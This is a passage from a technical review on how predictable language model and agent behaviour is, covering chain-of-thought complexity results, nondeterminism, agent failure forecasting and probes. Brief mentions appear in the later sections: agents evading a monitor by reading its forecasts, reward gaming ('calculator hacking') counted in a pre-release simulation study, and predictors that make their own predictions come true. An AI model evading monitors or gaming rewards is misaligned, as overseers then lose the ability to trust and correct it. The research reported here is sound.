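| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, and anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
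| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The second row holds because so few tokens leave few possible texts. If a model writes 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1, it could write 2^20, or about a million, texts. A wide circuit can try all of them at once, find the one that agrees with the model's choice at every position, and output that text's answer. When the number of tokens is proportional to log n, the number of texts is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays within TC0. This takes a little less depth than generating the tokens one at a time, but far more total computation.

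Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, which has a few internal states and moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token per machine step. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move, so the tape itself appears nowhere in the text. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer does three things:

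1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the machine was in the same place.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The second step needs an exact comparison of positions. Merrill and Sabharwal get this by slightly generalizing the normalization that transformers apply to their activations. They also assume idealized attention that averages equally over the best-matching tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine when the number of steps is unlimited. These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't prove that training finds them.

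An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer generating t tokens from an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, up to logarithmic factors, because each pass attends to all earlier tokens. A transformer that generates a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve only problems in P.

The chain can also be ordinary mathematics. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied arithmetic expressions whose numbers are remainders modulo a prime. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can give the value directly for expressions of every length. But five layers of constant width are enough if the transformer rewrites the expression repeatedly, carrying out one operation each time. In the experiments, networks that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while networks trained on worked solutions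 learned the tasks and also did well on longer inputs.

This format takes many more steps than the problem requires. An expression with 100 operations and no brackets has about 200 symbols, and each line is two symbols shorter than the last, so the whole solution has about 10,000 tokens. A parallel method can evaluate the expression in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its length. The length of a chain of thought therefore does not measure how many successive steps a predictor needs.

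### When a chain looks serial but isn't

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems they expected to need many successive steps. On the five-cup problem, networks without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, while shallow networks with a chain solved it. To check whether the extra training data explained the difference, they trained other networks to output the same intermediate results without reading them back. These did worse than the networks with a chain. They scored the chain by giving the network the correct tokens so far and measuring how often it predicted every next token correctly, instead of letting it write the whole chain on its own.

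Another problem they tested was repeated squaring. The network receives a prime p below 1,000, a starting number r and a row of squaring signs, and has to square r once for each sign, keeping only the remainder modulo p. Even one layer was enough with a chain of thought, but the networks had difficulty without one.

For a prime modulus p, this process has a shortcut. Squaring r n times gives r to the power 2^n, and by a theorem of Fermat only the remainder of that exponent modulo p − 1 matters. If p = 23 and r = 5, ten squarings give 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12, 6, 13, 8 and 18. The shortcut computes 2^10 = 1,024, which is 12 modulo 22, and then 5^12, which is 18 modulo 23. For a million squarings, the exponent is also 12 modulo 22, so the answer is still 18, and finding it takes only a few dozen multiplications. If the modulus is instead the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows a shortcut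 that works without the primes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't quite meet the conditions of the usual hardness assumption. A network's failure to answer without a chain is therefore weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

*Ceiling of a Task* gives a more careful test. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If a model's chain raises its accuracy above that ceiling, no shallow method can write the chain or a good approximation to it. Otherwise, one more pass over the chain would give the answer, and the whole procedure would be shallow yet beat the ceiling. The tokens of such a chain must therefore build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input, even if the chain is unreadable or misrepresents the model's reasoning. In experiments on problems like the one with the cups, small transformers with a chain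 reached perfect accuracy at every length and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it.

The cup problem is hard on random lists, not only on a few strange ones. Any list of moves can be disguised as a random one by adding a new random rearrangement after each move and undoing it before the next, with the last one left in place. Combining each move with the additions next to it gives a completely random list, and undoing the last rearrangement then gives the result of the original list. A shallow method that was right on 60% of random lists could therefore solve any list by trying many disguised versions in parallel and taking the most common answer. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such method exists for lists of every length. Most problems that people give to language models are different, because they can have a few hard cases among many easy ones.

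### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Many useful tasks may need long chains of dependent steps. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modeling physical systems requires more successive steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they conjecture that this is true of predicting cellular automata, simulating many moving bodies, choosing actions in sequence and answering mathematical questions.

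They also prove that repetition doesn't always add depth. Diffusion models refine an output over many rounds, but if the network doing the refining is in TC0, the whole procedure stays in TC0 however many rounds it takes.

The hypothesis limits prediction regardless of how the model works. If a model reliably gives the right answers to a class of problems, then any method that predicts its answers also solves those problems. If solving them takes many successive steps, the predictor must take many successive steps too, unless it gets the answer from somewhere else. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes and asks a model to factor the product knows what a correct model will reply without factoring anything.

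It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The paper says that Rule 110 can only be simulated step by step, a stronger claim than its P-completeness implies. It also says that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. Both possibilities matter to someone who only wants to know roughly what a model will do.

### How many steps a model must write

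The results so far show how many steps are enough. Proofs that fewer steps are not enough are rarer, and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of them. It covers transformers in which each attention head picks out a single token instead of averaging over many. In these models, finding the parity of n bits, multiplying n-digit numbers and finding a median each take at least on the order of n steps. Deciding whether one point leads to another in a network of one-way links without loops takes at least on the order of the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. The bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors.

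*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives bounds from a different restriction, on how much information attention can gather from earlier tokens. It notes that few lower bounds on chain length exist.

These bounds apply to the model, not to someone predicting its output. The previous section described a one-layer method for parity, which needs attention that averages over many tokens, and a logarithmic-depth method for the network of links. So a model may have to write thousands of tokens to reach an answer that a different kind of computation could reach in a few rounds.

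### Language models as universal computers

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, can carry out any computation without any change to its weights. The paper used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. Its memory is a queue of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the queue and deletes the first symbol.

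A small example has four symbols, one of which carries a mark (*). Each rule reads two symbols and adds back the first, marked if the second is marked and unmarked otherwise.

```
A  B  C* D     reads A B,   adds A
B  C* D  A     reads B C*,  adds B*
C* D  A  B*    reads C* D,  adds C
D  A  B* C
```

The mark has moved from C to its left neighbor, B. This mark can represent a Turing machine's position on its tape. Moving it left is easy, because each symbol is read together with the one on its right and can take over its mark. Moving it right requires signals that travel around the whole queue many times. For a queue of n symbols, the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues takes 2n steps to simulate a move to the left and n(n − 1)² + 3n steps for most moves to the right. With 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and most right moves take 980,400.

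Schuurmans and colleagues then translated Neary and Woods's universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system. This system has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and they wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens. The prompt is copies of the full list of rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the queue. The model replies with the output of the matching rule. They set the model to always output its most likely token, fixed all random seeds, and tested every rule. The model got all 2,027 right. Since every step of every computation uses one of these rules, they concluded that the model can run any program.

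This differs from how a chatbot normally generates text because the software has to add each reply to the end of a queue, which can be much longer than the model's context, and then move the model's view forward by one symbol. Also, 16 of the rules output two symbols instead of one. Without them the queue could never grow, and the system could only do computations that fit in the space taken up by their input. Schuurmans and colleagues call the version that allows two outputs extended autoregressive decoding.

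The model only looks up rules, and the computing power comes from the loop and the unlimited memory. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which is just a table of which symbol follows each group of three, is also universal with extended decoding.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the system to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols and found a prompt with which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follows every rule. They chose a model with public weights because an earlier result used a Gemini model that was later withdrawn, so outsiders could no longer check it. They then did the same with untrained networks with random weights. Instead of using a prompt, they trained a codebook that translates each symbol into a list of numbers the network can read, and translates the network's output back. With lists of 64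 numbers, they found a working codebook for all 30 sets of random weights they tried for each of three types of network.

They conclude that training gives a model a convenient interface to computing power it already had. That is true in their sense of the word, but a codebook of this size contains about 16,000 numbers, which is plenty to fit 1,857 rules. They also argue that when a language model fails at a task, the cause is not a lack of computational capacity, and the failure can in principle be attributed to the prompt. The same argument would apply to a 4-gram table, so universality is a poor guide to what a model can do with a prompt that somebody could actually find.

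A universal system can also allow enormous shortcuts. Someone who recognized which machine the queue encodes could run that machine directly and replace 980,400 calls to a language model with one table lookup.

### What no predictor can do

Universality does make some questions undecidable. One is whether the model will ever produce a certain word from a given prompt, with no limit on the length of the run. One can encode any program in the queue so that the word appears exactly when the program stops. A method that answered the question for every prompt would therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which no method can do. Running the model gives the answer if the word does appear, but if it hasn't appeared yet, nobody can be sure in general that it never will.

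When a process is limited to t steps, the only question is whether a predictor can be faster than running it. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that no predictor can be much faster for all programs.

1. Suppose a predictor takes any program and any input, and determines in far fewer than t steps whether the program will answer "yes" within t steps.
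2. Write a new program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks the predictor what that program will do when given its own text, and then does the opposite.
3. D takes only slightly longer than the predictor, so it finishes within t steps.
4. Give D its own text. If the predictor's result is that D will answer "yes", D answers "no". Otherwise, D answers "yes". Either way, the predictor is wrong.

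"Far fewer" here means fewer by more than a factor of about log t, which is the slowdown from running one program inside another on a standard Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction extends the result to language models, because it turns a program of t steps into a text of about t tokens. For some transformers, then, no method can predict the last of t tokens for every prompt in far fewer than t steps.

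That limit is far below the number of operations needed to run a large model. The model with 70 billion weights from earlier sections needs about 2.7 × 10^16 operations, including attention, to generate 100,000 tokens. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem excludes only predictors that take far fewer than 100,000 steps, so a predictor could use a hundred-billionth of the model's computation without contradicting the theorem.

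The program D is also specific to one predictor. A second predictor could predict D correctly, although it would fail on a program built from its own text. The theorem rules out a predictor that is fast and never wrong, but a developer may be satisfied with one that is right on 99% of users' prompts.

### Real contexts and ordinary text

Actual generations have a maximum length, which removes the undecidability. If a model stops after a million tokens, a million passes are enough to answer any question about what it writes. If it drops its oldest tokens and continues, always choosing the most likely next token, it must eventually repeat a context, and from then on its output loops. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that could in theory take 10^5,000 tokens, so questions about its output are decidable, but running the model until it repeats is not always a practical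 way to answer them.

Long exact computations also need very low error rates. A model that averages one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without one, and less than a 0.01% chance of writing 100,000 without one. Models can correct some mistakes, but then the text no longer follows a program that someone could have specified in advance.

Most text doesn't simulate a machine. A letter of complaint or a meeting summary contains few results that depend on a long series of earlier ones. Speculative decoding works because a much smaller model can correctly guess many of a larger model's tokens. Even a chain of thought may only spell out an answer that an observer could already have detected in the activations. None of the theorems establishes how common such cases are, so their frequency has to be measured.

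### Small differences that change the text

The proof that Gemini is universal relies on the model always giving the same reply to the same prompt. In practice, language models often give different replies to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely token.

One reason is rounding. Many models calculate with numbers that have only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 they can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. The order of additions can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many other users' requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then has a different context. Li and colleagues point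 out that proofs of the TC0 limit usually assume that rounding happens only at the end of a sum.

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so even the best guess at the full wording would have been right less than 8% of the time. When He changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were the same.

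This is sensitivity, not irreducibility. Fixing the order of the additions made the text reproducible but did not reduce the computation needed to predict it. Random sampling, which is designed to vary the choice among likely tokens, is similar because anyone with the random seed and otherwise identical software can reproduce the choices.

The first difference in He's experiment changed the wording but not the facts, because Queens is part of New York City. On reasoning problems, the answers can change too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the number and type of processors and the number of requests handled together. This changed the accuracy of a reasoning model with seven billion weights by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit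 ones removed most of the variation.

Some tokens affect the final answer much more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow and colleagues substituted other likely tokens at each position in a model's answer, had the model continue many times from each, and recorded the final answers. They used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of answers. In many texts they found what they call forking tokens, where a different choice led to very different outcomes. Some were as minor as a punctuation mark. A predictor that has seen only the text before such a token may only be able to give the odds of each outcome.

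Final answers usually vary less than wording, because many texts can lead to the same answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. This gain would have been impossible if different chains had led to unrelated answers. For such questions, the most common answer is a much better target for prediction than any particular text. But finding it may take just as much computation, because a hard problem is no easier for a predictor when many different wordings lead to the same correct answer.

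## Agents acting in an environment

When a language model only writes text, its weights, the prompt and the details of the software determine its output. An agent also calls tools, and its next input depends on their results. Someone who knew every weight would still lack some information needed to predict the run.

### What a predictor has to supply

An agent's trajectory includes text that the model didn't write, so a predictor has to supply more than the model's choices. For an agent that handles refunds for an airline, one step could involve all of these:

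| Part of the step | Example | What a predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | Look up the booking | The weights and the exact context |
| The tool's response | "Fare not refundable" | The tool's program and its data |
| The state of files or websites | An earlier step canceled the return flight | A record of every change so far |
| Other agents' actions | The customer's agent asks for a voucher | All of the above for that agent too |

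An agent's saved notes are also part of the state, so a second attempt at the same task may start from a different place.

An agent's environment can be harder to predict than the model. An agent asked for the millionth cell of Rule 30's center column might write ten lines of code and run them. Its decision to do so is easy to guess, but nobody knows a fast way to find what the code will print. In other cases, the person making the prediction lacks information, such as tomorrow's ticket price.

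Timing can also affect how consistently an agent performs. *ContractBench* (2026) gave 25 models tasks with deadlines and expiring credentials. Results were least consistent on the task that combined expiring credentials with limits on how often the agent could send requests, where seven models got different results on different runs.

When several agents act together, variation in each one's behavior becomes part of the others' environment. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), language models drove cars in simulated traffic. A car that tended to accelerate in one run did not reliably do so in the next, and in most runs the variation between calls to the model was larger than the differences between cars. A predictor could not have learned a driver's style in one run and used it to predict that driver's behavior in another.

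### Errors that compound and errors that don't

If a predictor gets each step of a 200-step run right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting the whole trajectory right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A 50% chance would require 99.65% accuracy per step, and a 90% chance would require 99.95%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to an agent's own mistakes. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks possible. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that one mistake ruins the task. The paper shows experimentally that accuracy changes over a long task, and notes that models may correct their mistakes.

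An agent's outcome can be much easier to predict than its path if the agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and once it has gone wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance of 200 steps without a mistake is about 13%, but the chance of being on track at the end is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. Different paths can also lead to the same outcome without any mistakes, as when two agents read the same files in a different order and then fix the same bug.

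With enough error correction, even a very long path becomes predictable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system made no errors. It sampled several answers for each move and chose one by voting. This puzzle has a shortcut, because the number of 0s at the end of the move number in binary gives the disk that moves. Move 479,806 ends in a single 0 in binary, so anyone can predict, without running a model, that the system will move the second-smallest disk.

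### How success falls with the length of a task

If an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. The model implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The evaluator METR had found a larger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% tasks were a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

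*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50%. The average risk still falls from 30% in the first hour to about 13% in the fifth, because most of the runs that get that far are on the safer tasks.

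Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in one release of METR's data are inconsistent with a risk that stays constant or falls. But the estimates rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

The exponential curve is still a reasonable rough forecast for many tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 trajectories to compare curves for 36 combinations of model and task. The exponential curve, which assumes a constant proportional decline, fit best in 28 of them. In the rest, accuracy mostly held up until a certain length and then dropped sharply, so tests on shorter tasks would have given little warning of the drop.

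### The same agent on the same task

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' runs differ, using 60,000 trajectories on 500 software-repair tasks. Three models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) were tested, with ten runs of each configuration. One agent's runs typically first differed at the fifth token. When the software always picked the most likely token, the rounding effects described in the previous section still made the runs differ, starting at about the 56th token.

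Such small differences can decide the outcome. In two runs on a task from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then planned its search in slightly different words. In one run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

The overall share of tasks solved varied much less, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of each configuration's ten runs. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so stable differences between tasks explain much of what looks like chance in a single run.

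Outcomes also often repeated in *ContractBench*, where 86.6% of 733 model–task pairs gave the same result on all three runs. These pairs may not be deterministic, since a model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time would still give three matching results 73% of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and found low consistency even in recent models. Their consistency measure is strict. It scores each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so four successes in five runs score only 0.36. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Somewhat surprisingly, most models coped well with simulated tool failures, while many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

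A predictor that only needs the agent's actions can ignore differences in wording. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models each attempted 100 tasks ten times. Llama's actions diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was less accurate on the tasks where its runs diverged early (71.7%) than on the others (85.8%). *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous instructions reduced consistency more than the choice of model did.

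### Do longer runs fail less systematically?

An agent that always makes the same mistake is easier to predict than one whose mistakes vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split error into bias, the error of the average result, and variance, the variation around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", and generally used at least 30 samples per question to measure it.

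If an agent's code passes a software test with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error. If the code fails the test in every run, the error is all bias. If it passes in 24 of 30 runs, variance makes up 80% of the error.

On science questions, software repair and safety questions, models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each software task at the median number of actions, the errors in the longer runs were less consistent, although average scores were similar. Larger models in one family made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

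Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from models released in 2025 and from tasks with clear correct answers. They warn, however, that bias could dominate if developers train a model toward a badly specified goal. Even if they are right, and individual failures are random and hard to predict, developers can still measure how often failures occur by running the model repeatedly.

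### Forecasting failure from the first steps

Many researchers have trained programs to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will fail. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how AUROC can mislead. One agent solved one Django task in nine of ten runs and another task in one of ten. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and give every run of a task that task's failure rate. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it would rank 81 correctly, tie on 18 and get one wrong. With ties counted as half, the predictor's AUROC would be 0.90, even though it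 can't tell which runs of either task will fail.

The same thing happened across 80,036 runs of coding agents. A predictor using only failure rates scored 0.945. When comparing attempts at the same task by the same model, a predictor that read the runs scored only 0.543 after five turns and 0.653 after 20. On 67,074 runs of a stronger model, a similar predictor stayed at about 0.5 throughout. *EarlyEval* (2026), a system that updates its forecast after every step, also stayed close to 0.5 in the first few steps.

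Failures were harder to predict for stronger agents. Across 17 models, the same-task score for predicting failure was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that stopping runs early would need a score of about 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile on one set of tasks. Knowing which tasks were hard was much more useful than stopping runs early. With a budget of two million tokens, agents solved 162 tasks when tasks were chosen by expected success and token use, compared with 53 when they were taken in turn.

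Recovery helps explain why early signs are so weak. In the example above, where an agent goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.1, being off track with ten steps left lowers the chance of finishing on track by 31 percentage points. With 50 steps left, the drop is only 0.3 points. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that research questions online. The agents' stated confidence predicted success well at the end, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60 halfway through. On one set of questions, the agents changed search direction in at least 87% of runs, so early confidence often concerned a search that the agent later abandoned.

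Prediction works better when earlier runs of the same task are available. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) converted each action and tool response into a list of numbers and compared new runs with about 33 labeled ones. The method reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on complete runs. A version for unfinished runs stopped 45% of them early on one benchmark, with 84% accuracy, and 37% on another, with 90% accuracy. It was near chance on a medical benchmark.

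On the first benchmark, stopping early saved 20% of the steps. If the predictor needs eight labeled runs that serve no other purpose, it has to monitor 40 more runs of the same task before it saves anything overall. Stopping early makes more sense in training, where developers run each task many times anyway. One version cut the computation for training by 47%, but the trained model solved 31.9% of test tasks instead of 35.0%.

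### Simulated environments

A developer can also build a copy of the environment and run the agent there. Each simulated run takes about as much computation as a real one, so this saves computation only when a sample of simulated runs replaces many real ones. The main advantage is that the developer sees the results before releasing the agent.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. When a misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared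 with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. This comparison includes only the categories that both methods covered.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation, partly because many rates barely changed. The simulation was furthest off on calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again using conversations from its own deployment. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

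The method simulates only one reply, so it leaves out most of the loop in which an agent's actions change what it sees next. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) simulated whole conversations for customer-service agents and ran 100 of them in under ten minutes. But tools that change records returned made-up responses, so the simulation could not test delays, side effects or lasting changes. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated office tools with real ones on 50 recorded runs, after reconstructing each real tool's state. Before a release, nobody has such records for the situations the new agent will create.

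### Forecasts that the agent can read

The previous section described a program that queries a predictor about its own behavior and then does the opposite. An agent can do the same if someone puts a forecast of its behavior in a file or on a web page that it reads. If its instructions are to choose whichever of two suppliers the forecast doesn't name, no forecast it reads can be right, although one it never sees still can be.

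Publishing a probability sometimes solves the problem. Let g(f) be the chance that the agent chooses supplier A after reading that this chance is f. The forecast is correct if g(f) = f. Some correct forecast exists whenever g is continuous. For example, if the agent chooses A with probability 1 − f, a forecast of 50% is correct. But if the agent always chooses the supplier with the lower forecast, and A in a tie, g drops from 1 to 0 when f exceeds 50%, and no published probability is correct.

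Forecasts can also make themselves true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to choose predictions that cause the predicted outcome. Early stopping has a milder version of this problem, even when the agent never reads the forecast. If software stops every run it predicts will fail and records those runs as failures, nobody learns which ones would have recovered.

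In practice, an agent can act against a forecast only if it sees the forecast in time and has a reason to respond. Most forecasts stay in a developer's records, and an agent fixing a bug has no reason to prove one wrong. Agents are more likely to act against forecasts when they negotiate or compete, or when they are trying to avoid a monitor whose forecasts they can read or reproduce.

Current models seem to have little special knowledge of their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Their predictions correlated at only 0.04 with their actual behavior, or 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked just as well, at 0.28. Training a model on records of its own behavior taught it to make some narrow predictions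 about itself, but also changed the behavior it was supposed to predict.

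## Predicting a run from its beginning or from internal activations

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token of an answer. A developer can stop it at that point and try to predict the rest of the run from the activations computed so far.

### What stopping early saves

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections reads a 500-token prompt and writes a 10,000-token answer. At 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, reading the prompt takes 7 × 10^13 operations and the full run takes about 1.5 × 10^15, so the prompt's share is just under 5%. Including attention, which takes more work for later tokens, lowers the share to 4.4%. If the prediction needs only activations from the middle layer, the software can skip the upper layers and halve that share. The prediction itself can be as simple as one multiplication and one addition for each of 8,192 activations,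 or about 16,000 operations, which is less than a billionth of the work on the prompt.

Depth falls much more than work, because one pass through the layers replaces 10,000. If the prediction is too uncertain to use, the model can continue from its stored keys and values, so very little computation is wasted. The savings are smaller for short answers. When the same prompt leads to a 100-token answer, reading the prompt takes 83% of the operations.

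Producing the predictor's training examples also takes computation. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that fewer than 1,000 labeled runs were often enough. In the example above, skipping about 1,050 answers saves as much computation as 1,000 full runs use. If the predictor is confident on 37% of prompts, the average on their multiple-choice datasets, the savings offset the training runs after about 2,800 prompts.

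### Training a linear probe

The usual predictor is a linear probe. To train one, researchers run the model on many prompts, save the activations h from one layer at the last prompt token, and record what happened, such as whether the model refused (y = 1) or not (y = 0). They use the last token because attention gives it access to the whole prompt. Ashok and May's probes were close to random on tokens from the first quarter of a question, and improved sharply at its end. The probe turns the activations into a probability:

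```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))
```

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b so that, on average, −ln(p) is small for runs with y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) is small for runs with y = 0. The language model doesn't change. To predict a quantity such as the length of the answer, researchers use w · h + b directly and minimize the squared error.

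Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method to predict whether a model would answer correctly. To get w, they averaged the activations for questions the model got right and subtracted the average for questions it got wrong. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for right answers and (2, 2) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (3, 1.5). A new question with activations (4, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0.5). The dot product of that with w is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 questions were enough for a reasonably good probe.

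### Skipping the explanation when the probe is confident

Ashok and May had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation and then an answer on 27 classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact checking. Their probe read layer 18 of 32 and predicted the answer the model would eventually give.

They also let the probe abstain. On a separate set of prompts, they found the lowest threshold q such that predictions with a probability of at least q were right 90% of the time. On new prompts, the system returned the probe's prediction if its probability was at least q, and otherwise let the model write its explanation. This cut the number of forward passes by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset and rose slightly on average. When the probe mispredicted the model's answer, that answer was often wrong anyway.

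The percentage saved is smaller when measured in operations than in forward passes. If a 300-token prompt leads to a 100-token explanation, skipping 65 of the 100 passes saves about 16% of the operations.

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that guarantee an error rate when new data resemble the data used for calibration. But the standard guarantee is for a rule that picks a set of possible answers, so it doesn't strictly apply to these thresholds. On one task, the confident predictions were right only 84% of the time.

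The same method predicted other behaviors, with very different coverage:

| Behavior | Share of prompts with a confident prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | 44% on one dataset, 15% on another |
| Breaking a required data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | About 4% |

High accuracy on such tasks can be misleading. If only 5% of answers break the required format, a probe that always predicts "no error" is right 95% of the time and passes a 90% threshold, but it never detects an error.

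### Does the probe add anything to the text?

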